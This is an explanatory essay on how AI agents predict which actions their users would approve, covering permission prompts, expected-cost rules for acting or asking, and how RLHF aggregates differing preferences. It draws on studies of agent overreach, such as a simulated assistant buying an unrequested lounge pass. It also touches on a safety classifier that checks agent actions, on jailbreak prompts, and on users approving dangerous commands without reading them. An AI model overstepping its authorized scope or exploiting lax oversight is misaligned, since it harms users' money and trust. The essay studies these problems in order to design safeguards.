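# The average-user problem when AI agents predict what their users would approve

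## What it means to predict a user's approval

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages, moving files or buying things. Its core is a large language model, a program that learned from a large amount of text to produce more text. Developers connect the model to a memory of earlier exchanges and to outside services such as a calendar or a payment account. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who types "book a flight". From those three words, the agent works out that it needs a travel reservation tool and the user's name and date of birth, plans to search, pay and book, and then calls the tool.

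An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. This is the user for a personal assistant, but it may be the employer for an agent at work. The agent will make some decisions differently from how the principal would have made them. The obvious safeguard is a permission prompt, a request that the user allow or deny one action before the agent takes it.

### Why an agent cannot ask every time

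Permission prompts work tolerably on phones because an app requests only a handful of things, such as the user's location. An agent may need several pieces of personal data for a single request, and nobody can list them in advance. Wu and colleagues conclude that constant interruption defeats the automation people wanted from the agent. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, also concedes that confirming every step "would often be impractical". It adds that frequent trivial confirmations could train people to click yes to everything.

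There is evidence that people approve prompts without reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure is weak evidence by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt partway through the session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers guarding their own files may well do better, but the setting is less likely to explain the decline over a session. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which suggests that people still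 read a question when it seems worth reading.

An agent must sometimes act without asking the user. It then has to rely on an approval prediction, which is an estimate of whether the user would approve an action they have not been asked about. Agents need these predictions mostly when they take initiative, meaning they act beyond what the user explicitly told them to do. An agent's autonomy level is how much it may do before it must ask or report.

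*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, lists four choices for an agent: stay silent, ask, assist (offer a suggestion or a draft that the user can ignore), and act.

### Three points at which a system guesses

As it works, an agent guesses what its user would approve. OpenAI wants it to do so within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which sets out the sub-goals the agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must stop and check. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant first proposes a scope of flights, three hotel nights and ground transport, for $4,000 in total. The assistant still has to fill in details within that scope. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes default behaviour as the assistant's "best guess" where nobody has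 stated a preference, and notes that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation.

In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an ordinary agent's behaviour as π(a | s, h), the probability of taking action a given the state of the environment s and the agent's internal record h. A personalized agent follows π(a | s, h, p_u), where p_u represents the preferences of user u. If neither p_u nor the record brings in anything about the individual, two users in the same situation get the same treatment. A model that predicts approval without information about the individual is a pooled predictor.

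A second prediction of what the user would approve can come from a classifier, a separate model that checks each action before it runs. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier substitutes for a human approver, and one danger it is meant to catch is an agent that "takes initiative beyond what the user would approve". It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls from the session. For a travel assistant, the classifier's input would include a request to get to the airport and a payment of $25, but not the user's bank balance unless the user had mentioned it.

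The third point comes earlier, when developers build the training data for agents and classifiers. An approval label records a judgement about whether the user would approve an action, and the person or model that makes the judgement is the labeler. For *Proactive Agent* (2024), Lu, Yang and colleagues had three annotators mark each offer of unrequested help as accept, reject, or reject all, which meant that the situation called for no help. The majority vote set the label. The researchers then trained a model to imitate these labels and set the agent the goal of maximizing its expected acceptance rate, counting silence as a success when the user needed nothing. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) takes its training labels from the same data release. Majority voting is common elsewhere too. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate a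 computer, three annotators judged whether each of 2,264 actions stayed on task, and a vote settled their disagreements.

### The lounge pass

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of eighteen actions. The day's tasks required eleven of them, including a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning that they went beyond the task the user had assigned. In one of these, the assistant was arranging the airport trip and considered buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had asked for. The pass cost less than the required ride, so the difference between them is not price.

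In the group that had to allow or deny every action, 11 of 34 people approved the pass and 30 approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had requested either. No real money was at stake, so the exact rates warrant some caution. Still, overreach and disapproval are clearly different, and Yan measures them separately. The task determines whether an action is overreach, but people differ in which actions they welcome, and some want a say even over the ride.

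Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle an optional add-on or pass they had not asked for. They could let the assistant go ahead automatically, have it ask first, or never allow it to go ahead. This section uses three invented users, one for each answer.

The business traveller flies twice a month at an employer's expense and works in lounges, so the assistant should buy the pass without further comment.

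The budget traveller has planned the trip down to the last twenty dollars and would say no however politely the assistant asked.

The ask-first traveller has the money, quite likes lounges, and might well say yes if asked on the day, but objects to software buying anything without permission, whatever the price.

The ask-first traveller shows that "approve" is ambiguous. An assistant might correctly predict that this person would accept the offer of a pass, buy one for that reason, and still have done something the person would have forbidden. The assistant needs to predict whether the person would approve of the action as it would actually take it, which here means buying the pass without asking. Labels of the kind Lu and colleagues collected record whether somebody would accept an offer, so they are good evidence about when to make offers but weaker evidence about when to act without asking.

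Tang and colleagues go further. In their framework, the agent keeps a ledger of permissions the user has verifiably given, and it can never add one based on an estimate of the user's willingness. So no prediction, however confident, entitles the assistant to buy the pass. The rule protects the traveller who wants to be asked first well, but it does less for the business traveller, who must first grant a general permission ("get whatever makes the trip easier") and may never get round to it. A builder who adopts the rule still needs predictions to decide which questions are worth asking and what a loosely worded permission covers.

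By applying the same policy to different people, the assistant can make two kinds of mistake. It takes an unwanted action if it buys the pass for the budget traveller, who would have refused the purchase. It asks a needless question if it stops the business traveller on the way into a meeting to ask about $25, because that traveller would have preferred not to be asked.

### How users differ

Users can differ in whether they would approve an action, how bad an unwanted action would be for them, and how much they mind being asked. The three travellers differ in all of these ways.

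| User | Approves an unasked purchase? | Cost of an unwanted purchase | Cost of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business traveller | Yes | Small: one more receipt to explain | High: breaks into work |
| Budget traveller | No | Large: the money was for food | Low |
| Ask-first traveller | No, but may accept an offer | Little money, much lost trust | Close to nothing: wants to be asked |

Predicting only yes or no, as in the first column, leaves out how much a mistake or a question would cost the user. Suppose two new users each have a 90% chance of approving the purchase. An unwanted pass would be a $5 nuisance for the first user. The second user's account is close to its overdraft limit, so an unwanted charge would cost $60 with the bank's fees. Answering a question costs either of them about $2 worth of attention. The expected cost of buying without asking is 0.1 × $5 = $0.50 for the first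 user and 0.1 × $60 = $6 for the second. The assistant should therefore buy for the first user and ask the second, though its approval prediction is the same for both. If the second user is driving and a question would cost $10, asking becomes worse than buying, and it may be best not to buy the pass. An agent that maximises its acceptance rate would miss these differences because it counts every rejection the same, however much it cost the user.

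People usually describe users in other terms: risk tolerance, expertise, working style. None of these lines up neatly with a single column.

Risk tolerance mostly affects how much a user minds an unwanted action. A cautious person and a relaxed one may both think the pass is worth the price, yet feel very differently about a purchase that turns out to be wrong. Risk tolerance also affects whether a user approves when the outcome is uncertain, for instance if the pass is non-refundable and the flight may be cancelled.

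Expertise affects all three. A seasoned flyer knows whether the terminal has a lounge worth $25, can answer a question about it in two seconds, and knows how to get a refund. A first-time flyer may need to look up what a lounge pass includes before answering, so the question takes more effort and the agent learns less from the answer. Wu and colleagues, reviewing earlier work on privacy, note that willingness to share data also varies with technical literacy and past experience.

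Working style mainly affects how much a user minds being asked a question. Some people hand over a job and want to hear about it when it is finished, while others like to steer. Working style can also determine whether a user approves of an action, as it does for the ask-first traveller. How much one person minds a question also changes within a day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how far they trust the agent, time and fatigue. The participants also cared about whether they could undo an action. Being able to undo it makes a wrong guess less harmful for everyone, though not equally.

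### The average, the typical and the reasonable user

When a system knows nothing about the individual, its builders tend to use an imagined user instead. They have at least three to choose from and often switch between them. Anthropic compares its classifier with "an average user" in one paragraph and "a typical user" in another. OpenAI tells its models to assume goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". Lim and Neo (2026) measure agents against what "a reasonable user would expect" in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*.

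The average user values an action at the mean of what it is worth to everyone. The typical user is the most common kind and gives the same answer as the largest group. The reasonable user is partly a standard for how people should act. In law, where the term is commonly used, ordinary people tend to place reasonable conduct somewhere between what people usually do and what they ideally would do.

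In a group of ten people using the travel assistant, the pass might be worth $30 to six of them, leaving each $5 ahead, while the purchase leaves each of the other four $40 worse off. The typical user would approve, but the average user would not, because the total is 6 × $5 − 4 × $40 = −$130, a loss of $13 per person. The reasonable user may give a third answer, that an assistant sent to arrange a ride should ask before spending money on extras, and counting users can neither establish nor refute this. The typical and average users' answers could also be reversed if most people lost from the purchase but a few gained enormously.

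What the typical user would approve can also depend on which group is measured. Among the people in the experiment who judged every action, most refused the pass. In another group, whose members had set their own standing rules beforehand, 19 of the 31 who received a prompt about the pass approved it. Those 31 had chosen to decide about spending case by case, so the two groups are not strictly comparable, and Yan cannot say why the second was more willing. Still, a builder trying to predict the typical user's decision would expect refusal based on the first group and approval based on the second.

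### What a builder has to decide, and in what order

1. Settle what the task itself authorizes. The $35 ride needs no theory of the user's tastes beyond any wish to confirm payments.
2. Decide which actions require actual permission however confident the prediction. Permanent deletion and large payments are likely candidates.
3. For the actions that remain, find out how far users differ, and measure approval, the cost of an unwanted action and the cost of a question separately. Where nearly everyone agrees and mistakes are cheap, one standard will do and the work can stop here.
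4. Check whose judgement the approval labels record before relying on any predictor that learned from them.
5. Give users a way to state what they want. Xu and colleagues observe that stated preferences are highly informative but sparse, so this step will leave gaps.
6. Fill some of the gaps from each user's past decisions.
7. Choose a default for everything still open, and say whether it follows the average, the typical or the reasonable user. A new user meets the default on the first day, but its proper content depends on what the earlier steps leave uncovered.
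8. Test the result user by user. An assistant that always buys the pass would be right about six of the ten imagined users and wrong, expensively, about the same four people every time they travel.

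## What one standard does to users who differ

More training data may not help the four travellers who are worse off whenever the assistant buys the lounge pass, because the mistake can come from averaging across users. A builder may average the harm unwanted actions do to users, users' approval, or their preferences among several actions, and each average leads to a different kind of error.

### When to act and when to ask

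Let p be the chance that a user would approve an action, c the cost to that user of an unwanted action, and q the cost of a question. An agent that acts without asking does harm only when the user would have refused, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. An agent that asks pays q every time and then does what the user wants. Acting is better when

(1 − p)c < q, or equivalently p > 1 − q/c.

Two users with the same p can need different treatment, as with the two new users offered the lounge pass. If p = 0.9 and q = 1, acting has an expected loss of 0.5 for a user with c = 5 and 5 for a user with c = 50, so the agent should act for the first user and ask the second.

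Suppose nine users in ten have c = 5 and the tenth has c = 50. The average c is 9.5. An agent given only the average computes 0.1 × 9.5 = 0.95, just under 1, and acts for everyone.

| Rule | Cost to the nine users with c = 5 | Cost to the user with c = 50 | Total per ten users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 4.5 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Personal rule | 4.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

Always acting is the better of the two uniform policies, but only by half a unit, and one user bears more than half of the resulting loss. The pooled rule is also fragile. If a change in the tenth user's finances raised their c from 50 to 56, the average would pass 10 and the agent would start asking all ten users, nine of them needlessly.

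Using averages can even lead a builder to choose the worse uniform policy. People with a lot to lose may also refuse more often. If p is 0.95 for the nine users and 0.5 for the tenth, the average p is 0.905. Multiplying the average chance of refusal by the average c gives 0.095 × 9.5 ≈ 0.90, so the agent still acts. The actual expected loss is 9 × 0.25 + 25 = 27.25 per ten users, nearly three times the loss from asking everybody. A builder limited to one policy should calculate (1 − p)c for each kind of user and average the results.

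*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out the expected-utility form of this rule. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read a user's email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and drafted an appointment, whichever had the highest expected utility.

If the agent can also do nothing, there are two thresholds. Let b be the benefit of a wanted action. Doing nothing is worth 0, asking is worth pb − q, and acting is worth pb − (1 − p)c. The agent should do nothing when p is below q/b, act when p is above 1 − q/c, and ask in between. With b = 10 and q = 1, it should ask a user with c = 5 when p is between 0.1 and 0.8, and a user with c = 50 when p is between 0.1 and 0.98. If q is large enough, the range for asking disappears and the agent has to choose between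 acting and doing nothing.

LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz also pointed out that the utilities change with circumstances, because an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on another task.

People seem to weigh the same things when they decide for themselves. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) reports experiments in which people chose between acting and asking. A model based on expected regret, which combines uncertainty with how bad a mistake would be, explained their choices better than models that left out either factor.

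The burden a question places on the user also affects how long an agent should try by itself first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a stuck agent that can either keep searching or ask a busy person. The agent should ask at once if the burden is 1.5 units or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. A fixed limit on attempts would suit only users whose time is worth roughly what the builder assumed.

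All of this assumes that the answer to a question is correct. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) instead considers a robot that diagnoses its own failures and can consult a person who answers correctly 80% of the time. When a question costs 3 units, the robot should ask if its own diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. At a cost of 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and at a cost of 10, the robot should never ask.

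Permission prompts need the same correction. If a user notices only a share s of the actions they would refuse on reflection, a question prevents s(1 − p)c of harm and is worthwhile only when that exceeds q. For the user with c = 50, s must be above 0.2. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate a question to this user prevents 0.68 units of harm, which is less than q = 1. Acting without asking still has an expected harm of 5, so the builder has to make questions rare enough for people to read them, or have the agent drop the action when its benefit is small.

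The rule covers only actions that the agent is allowed to take. Tang and colleagues combine interruptions, questions, errors and loss of privacy into one sum, but keep authorization outside it.

### What a pooled predictor learns

To apply the rule, an agent needs an estimate of p. Developers can get one by training a predictor on approval labels with log loss. If the predictor gives approval a probability of x, the loss is −log x when the user approves and −log(1 − x) when the user refuses. A predictor that cannot tell users apart gives them all the same x, so when a share s of them approve, its average loss is −s log x − (1 − s) log(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives x = s, so the predictor learns the share of users who approve.

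Suppose a coding agent wants to install a missing package. Novices approve 20% of the time and experts 90%, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. A predictor that gives every user the same estimate will learn to predict 55%, even with unlimited data. This is calibrated overall, since 55% of users do approve, and it would pass a calibration check on any data with the same mix. But it is 35 points too high for every novice and 35 too low for every expert.

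If the agent must give every user the same answer, the best one is yes, which is wrong for 80% of novices and 10% of experts, or 45% overall. Answering no for novices and yes for experts is wrong only 15% of the time. The pooled predictor's loss is 0.688, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss, so a builder who saw it might conclude that nobody could predict whether users would approve this action. Knowing each user's group would reduce the loss to 0.413.

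Majority voting makes the prediction more confident, but users still differ as much as before. If three labelers drawn at random from this mixed population judge each case, the majority approves 57% of the time. With 101 labelers, the majority approves about 84% of the time. A predictor trained on those votes would give approval a probability of about 84%, even though half of the users would still be novices who usually refuse.

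Mismatches also add up across kinds of decision. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong on all three. Many more people get a partial mismatch. If a default suits 80% of users on each of three unrelated matters, it suits only 51% on all three.

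### Why training on comparisons can favour a compromise

Many labels record a labeler's preference between two options rather than a yes or no. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to assign scores that fit these choices, then train the language model to produce high-scoring output. The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a labeler prefers option a to option b is e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), where u(a) and u(b) are the options' scores and are the same for every labeler.

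Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when labelers disagree, these scores rank options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of being preferred to another option. As a voting rule, Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score.

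*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how training methods combine people's preferences, gives a short version of the proof. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, which is its Borda count. An option's predicted win rate rises with its score, so an option with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score.

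Real reward models cannot score each option independently, because the same parameters score every option. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a restricted model can rank one option above another even when every labeler prefers the other. Borda count is therefore a good but inexact description of what training does.

Suppose five users compare three ways an agent could handle the lounge pass: acting alone, acting and then reporting, and asking first. Three users rank them in that order. The other two rank acting and then reporting first, asking second, and acting alone last.

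| Option | Points from the three users | Points from the two users | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Acting and reporting | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Asking | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Acting and reporting wins, although most users rank acting alone first. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these rankings predicts that 58% of users prefer acting and reporting to acting alone, but the actual figure is 40%.

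The compromise wins only because the list includes asking, which nobody ranks first. If asking were removed, acting alone would win by three votes to two. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) produced the same reversal using favourite colours instead of actions. They trained a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on 2,048 simulated comparisons from a population with the same pattern of preferences. RLHF settled almost entirely on the compromise when there were three colours to choose from, but it settled on the majority's favourite when there were two.

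Adding an option can also change the winner. Suppose the list contains two versions of acting alone that differ only in the wording of a log entry, and everyone ranks them next to each other. The better version now scores 11, while acting and reporting scores 9. Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be a particular problem for language models, because sampled responses often include many paraphrases of the same answer. A builder who collects comparisons between agent behaviours affects the outcome by choosing which behaviours to list.

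Whether the compromise is desirable depends on how strongly people feel, which rankings don't measure. Suppose a report is a trivial nuisance to each of the three users, a harm of 1, while a purchase they never heard about would harm each of the other two by 20. The total harm is then 3 if the agent acts and reports, and 40 if it acts without reporting. If instead a report harms each of the three by 5 and silence harms each of the other two by only 1, the totals are 15 and 2. Borda count picks the compromise in both cases because the rankings are identical.

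Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and that critics accuse it of favouring bland options. Bland options often suit an agent. Few people object strongly to one more line of text reporting what the agent did, and the report gives them a chance to return a purchase or reverse an edit. The case for bland options is much weaker when nobody can reverse the action. A report that the agent has deleted a folder is little use to someone who would have refused. A compromise among five people also doesn't replace the consent of a sixth who wants to be asked.

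With only two options, no compromise is possible and Borda count becomes a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. These users would slightly rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but the poorer minority badly needs the information. RLHF teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, although mentioning it would do more good on average. Borda count uses how each person ranks an option, not how much they value it, so a $60 overdraft charge and a $5 nuisance count the same if each is somebody's last choice.

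### Detecting hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose distributional preference learning, which helps detect disagreement that a single score would hide by giving each option a range of possible scores. In one version, each option has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the chance that a labeler prefers a to b is Φ((μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An option gets a large variance if people's choices about it are inconsistent, and more data will not shrink that variance if the labelers really disagree. For a whole dataset, r² measures the share of the variation in scores that the options themselves explain. The rest comes from something missing from the data, such as who the labeler was.

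One test of the method used a dataset in which some comparisons recorded which response was more helpful and others which was more harmless, with no labels to tell the model which was which. In the version with means and variances, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. A version that spreads scores over fixed categories gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. Both versions detected the conflict. But 0.53 is the value for mixed data in one version and for a single objective in the other, so a builder should compare datasets within one version rather than look for a universal cut-off.

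The range of scores can also make a system more cautious. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25% of these prompts. When they used the category version and judged each response by the bottom 1% of its range, the figure fell to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. An agent could similarly ask before taking any action with a wide range of approval scores. But the method does not identify who objects, and it cannot distinguish a divided population from labelers who are careless about one kind of action.

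Repeated labels from the same person help distinguish users who disagree with each other from users who are undecided. The 55% approval rate for installing a package could come from a population in which everyone is undecided and approves 55% of the time. A person's answers in two similar situations would then match about half the time (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505). In the population of novices and experts, they would match 75% of the time. One label per person cannot distinguish these populations, however many people are asked. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result for comparisons. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of labeler and how common each is.

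How quickly people choose can indicate how strongly they feel. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses a standard psychological model of decision-making to recover the true average preference of anonymous labelers from their choices and response times. This may work poorly for permission prompts, where a fast yes can come from habit as easily as from conviction.

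### Other ways to combine preferences

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) argues that a loss function acts as an implicit rule for combining preferences, whether or not the developer meant to choose one. Data preparation can also change the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before they fit the reward model. This replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head majority contests they win. In the example, acting alone wins two contests, acting and reporting wins one, and asking wins none. The majority-vote step, which looks like noise removal, would therefore teach the assistant to buy the pass without mentioning it.

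Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the options so that no other assignment beats it on average in head-to-head votes. If one option beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it, so it too would choose acting alone. If majorities run in a circle, with a beating b, b beating c, and c beating a, the lottery gives each option some chance of being chosen. In the colour experiment, a training method that approximates maximal lotteries returned each colour about a third of the time when preferences were circular, whereas RLHF settled on one arbitrarily. Random choice is harmless for colours, but few people would want an assistant that randomly spends their money without asking a third of the time, so an agent facing circular preferences about such a decision should probably ask.

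In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how much average utility users can lose when one rule serves everybody. They describe RLHF as serving a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's comparisons. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method delivers. The worst-case distortion depends on β, which measures how reliably people pick the option they value more. For large β, it is about β/2 for maximal lotteries and at least about β for RLHF. With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is about 2.5 at β = 5. These are worst cases, so a real population may lose far less.

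An agent that has information about its users can avoid this limit. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two responses and two equally common types of user. Each type values a different response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that ignores the user's type yields an average value of 0.5, while one that gives each type its preferred response yields 1.

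The researchers also tested a method that learns from overlapping groups, such as those based on age, coffee expertise and working from home, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning, a training method based on maximal lotteries, gave everyone the same mix of coffees and had a distortion of 1.28 for its worst-served group. The group-aware method reduced this to 1.08. Serving the four coffees at random scored 1.12, also better than Nash learning. The methods that learned one policy for everybody raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. The researchers chose the groups partly by judgement after looking at a sample of the data, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other populations.

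Separate models have a drawback too, because each one learns from less data. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) treat this as a trade-off between the bias from pooling people who differ and the variance from small samples. They reduce the variance by having all users share one learned description of the options, or by grouping similar users. Partial pooling makes the same trade-off separately for each user.

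Any pooled rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three users who want the assistant to act alone falsely ranked acting and reporting last, the scores would be 6 for acting alone, 5 for asking and 4 for acting and reporting, so acting alone would win. Paid labelers who will never use the agent have little reason to misreport, but employees labeling data for an agent their whole office will share have more. Park and colleagues design charges for feedback that make honesty the best strategy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting, such as following one labeler chosen at random.

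### When averaging does no harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks options by their true average utility if people's departures from the average behave like random noise that is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. That assumption is reasonable for slips and hasty clicks, but it fails for the lounge pass because people disagree much more about the agent buying it silently than about the agent asking first.

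Even a correct average may suit few of the users it describes. One rule can serve all users without leaving anyone worse off only if the same action is best for each of them. With p = 0.9 and q = 1, the agent should act for anyone whose c is below 10. Users with c = 2 and c = 9 can therefore share a rule, even though a mistake hurts the second more than four times as much as the first. A user with c = 11 needs a different rule, because the agent should not act for them. A builder therefore needs to find out how many users have a c below 10 and how many have a c above it.

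## Measuring how far users differ in expertise, working style and risk tolerance

No one appears to have published a count of how many users of a real agent would lose little from an unwanted action and how many would lose a lot. Researchers have instead recorded how often people let an agent run unsupervised, when they step in, and which requests they say they would refuse. These measures depend on both the person and the task, and a builder needs to know how much of the variation comes from each.

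### Expertise

The most extensive data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how users with different amounts of experience supervise the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent run without permission prompts, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) among users with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users.

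People who give the agent more freedom also stop it more often. This may be partly because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while someone who auto-approves has to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when approving by hand and 21% when auto-approving. Moving from 20% to 40% auto-approval would then raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%, even if nobody watched more closely. Such a wide gap between the two modes seems unlikely, so something else probably contributes. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and may be better at noticing when to step in.

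Users can interrupt an agent for reasons other than disapproval. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to give the agent missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 7% came from users who had enough help to continue on their own. A builder who treated every interruption as disapproval would overestimate how hard experienced users are to please.

The rise in auto-approval doesn't prove that individual users relax over time. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the 80 stop using the agent, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%, though nobody has changed their habits. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first session, and Anthropic describes no such tracking. The data also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, five months before publication,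 so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keen to delegate from the start. The default settings at the time required approval for each action, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default.

These rates are also shares of sessions, not of people. A rate of 20% could mean that one new user in five always auto-approves, or that every new user does so in one session out of five. A personal setting would work well in the first case, but in the second the agent would need to know what was different about that one session.

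Session counts measure familiarity with the agent, not knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate each user's apparent expertise at the task on a five-point scale, across about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people. The agent took about 5 actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work. Once the researchers accounted for the kind of task, its value and the user's occupation, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from bottom to top. The comparison is also slightly circular, because the model judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions, and an agent can do more with precise directions.

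Expertise matters most when something goes wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. This suggests that unwanted actions harm novices more, because they are less able to get the agent back on track, although Anthropic did not study unwanted actions separately. Users above novice level differed much less from one another. Sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Builders may therefore gain more from recognising novices than from grading the expertise of other users.

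The expertise rating applies to a user's knowledge of a particular task. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never used Python may be an expert on the rules a script has to enforce. Users can also be familiar with chatbots but new to agents. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students using a general-purpose agent, describes them as "AI-literate but new to agentic delegation", since none had used a comparable agent before. Asking users once, at sign-up, whether they are experts would miss most of these differences.

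### Working style

To see how people differ on the same task, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, gave 20 people a browser agent and ten identical tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000. Each person also chose ten tasks of their own. The agent proposed one action at a time, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take over. The researchers recorded 400 task attempts and summarised each user with four measures:

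- **Frequency** is the number of interventions divided by the total number of actions. An intervention is an unbroken run of actions by the user.
- **Intensity** is the number of actions the user took divided by the number the agent took.
- **Position** is how far through a task the user's actions fall on average, from near 0 at the start to 1 at the end.
- **Handback rate** is the share of interventions after which the agent acts again.

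Suppose a task takes ten actions and the user takes the fourth, fifth and tenth. That makes two interventions, so the frequency is 2/10 = 0.2. The intensity is 3/7 ≈ 0.43, the position is (4 + 5 + 10)/30 ≈ 0.63, and the handback rate is 0.5, because the agent acts again after only one of the interventions.

Guo and colleagues then sorted the 20 users into four styles.

| Style | How often the user steps in | When | What happens next |
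|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | No clear pattern | The agent finishes most tasks alone |
| Takeover | Infrequently | Late | The user usually finishes the task |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many actions | Fairly late | Control passes back and forth |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The agent gets control back |

Users differ widely, but the number of distinct styles is less certain. The researchers requested four groups, and the clustering method returns however many are requested. The groups averaged only five people each, and users may instead lie along a continuum. Users also stepped in for reasons that had little to do with style, such as the agent getting stuck in a loop or being unable to operate a page. Some discovered a preference only by watching the agent. For example, a person who had asked for toothpaste might realise that the brand mattered when the agent picked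 the wrong one.

Guo and colleagues trained models on these records to predict when a user will step in, and report that training improved accuracy by 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points. Each model was trained on all the styles together and compared with itself before training, so these gains don't measure the benefit of knowing a user's style. The untrained models were also very poor. The better of the two trained models, Gemma 27B, reached 85.3% accuracy, exactly what it would have scored by always predicting that the user would not step in. It caught about 8 of the 37 interventions in the test data and gave about 8 false alarms.

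Accuracy is a bad measure when interventions are rare, so the researchers also used a timing score that rewards a prediction at the right step and penalises early false alarms. Never predicting an intervention scores 0, always predicting one scores 0.151, and the trained Gemma model scored 0.303. Claude 4 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2025, scored 0.293 without training on these users.

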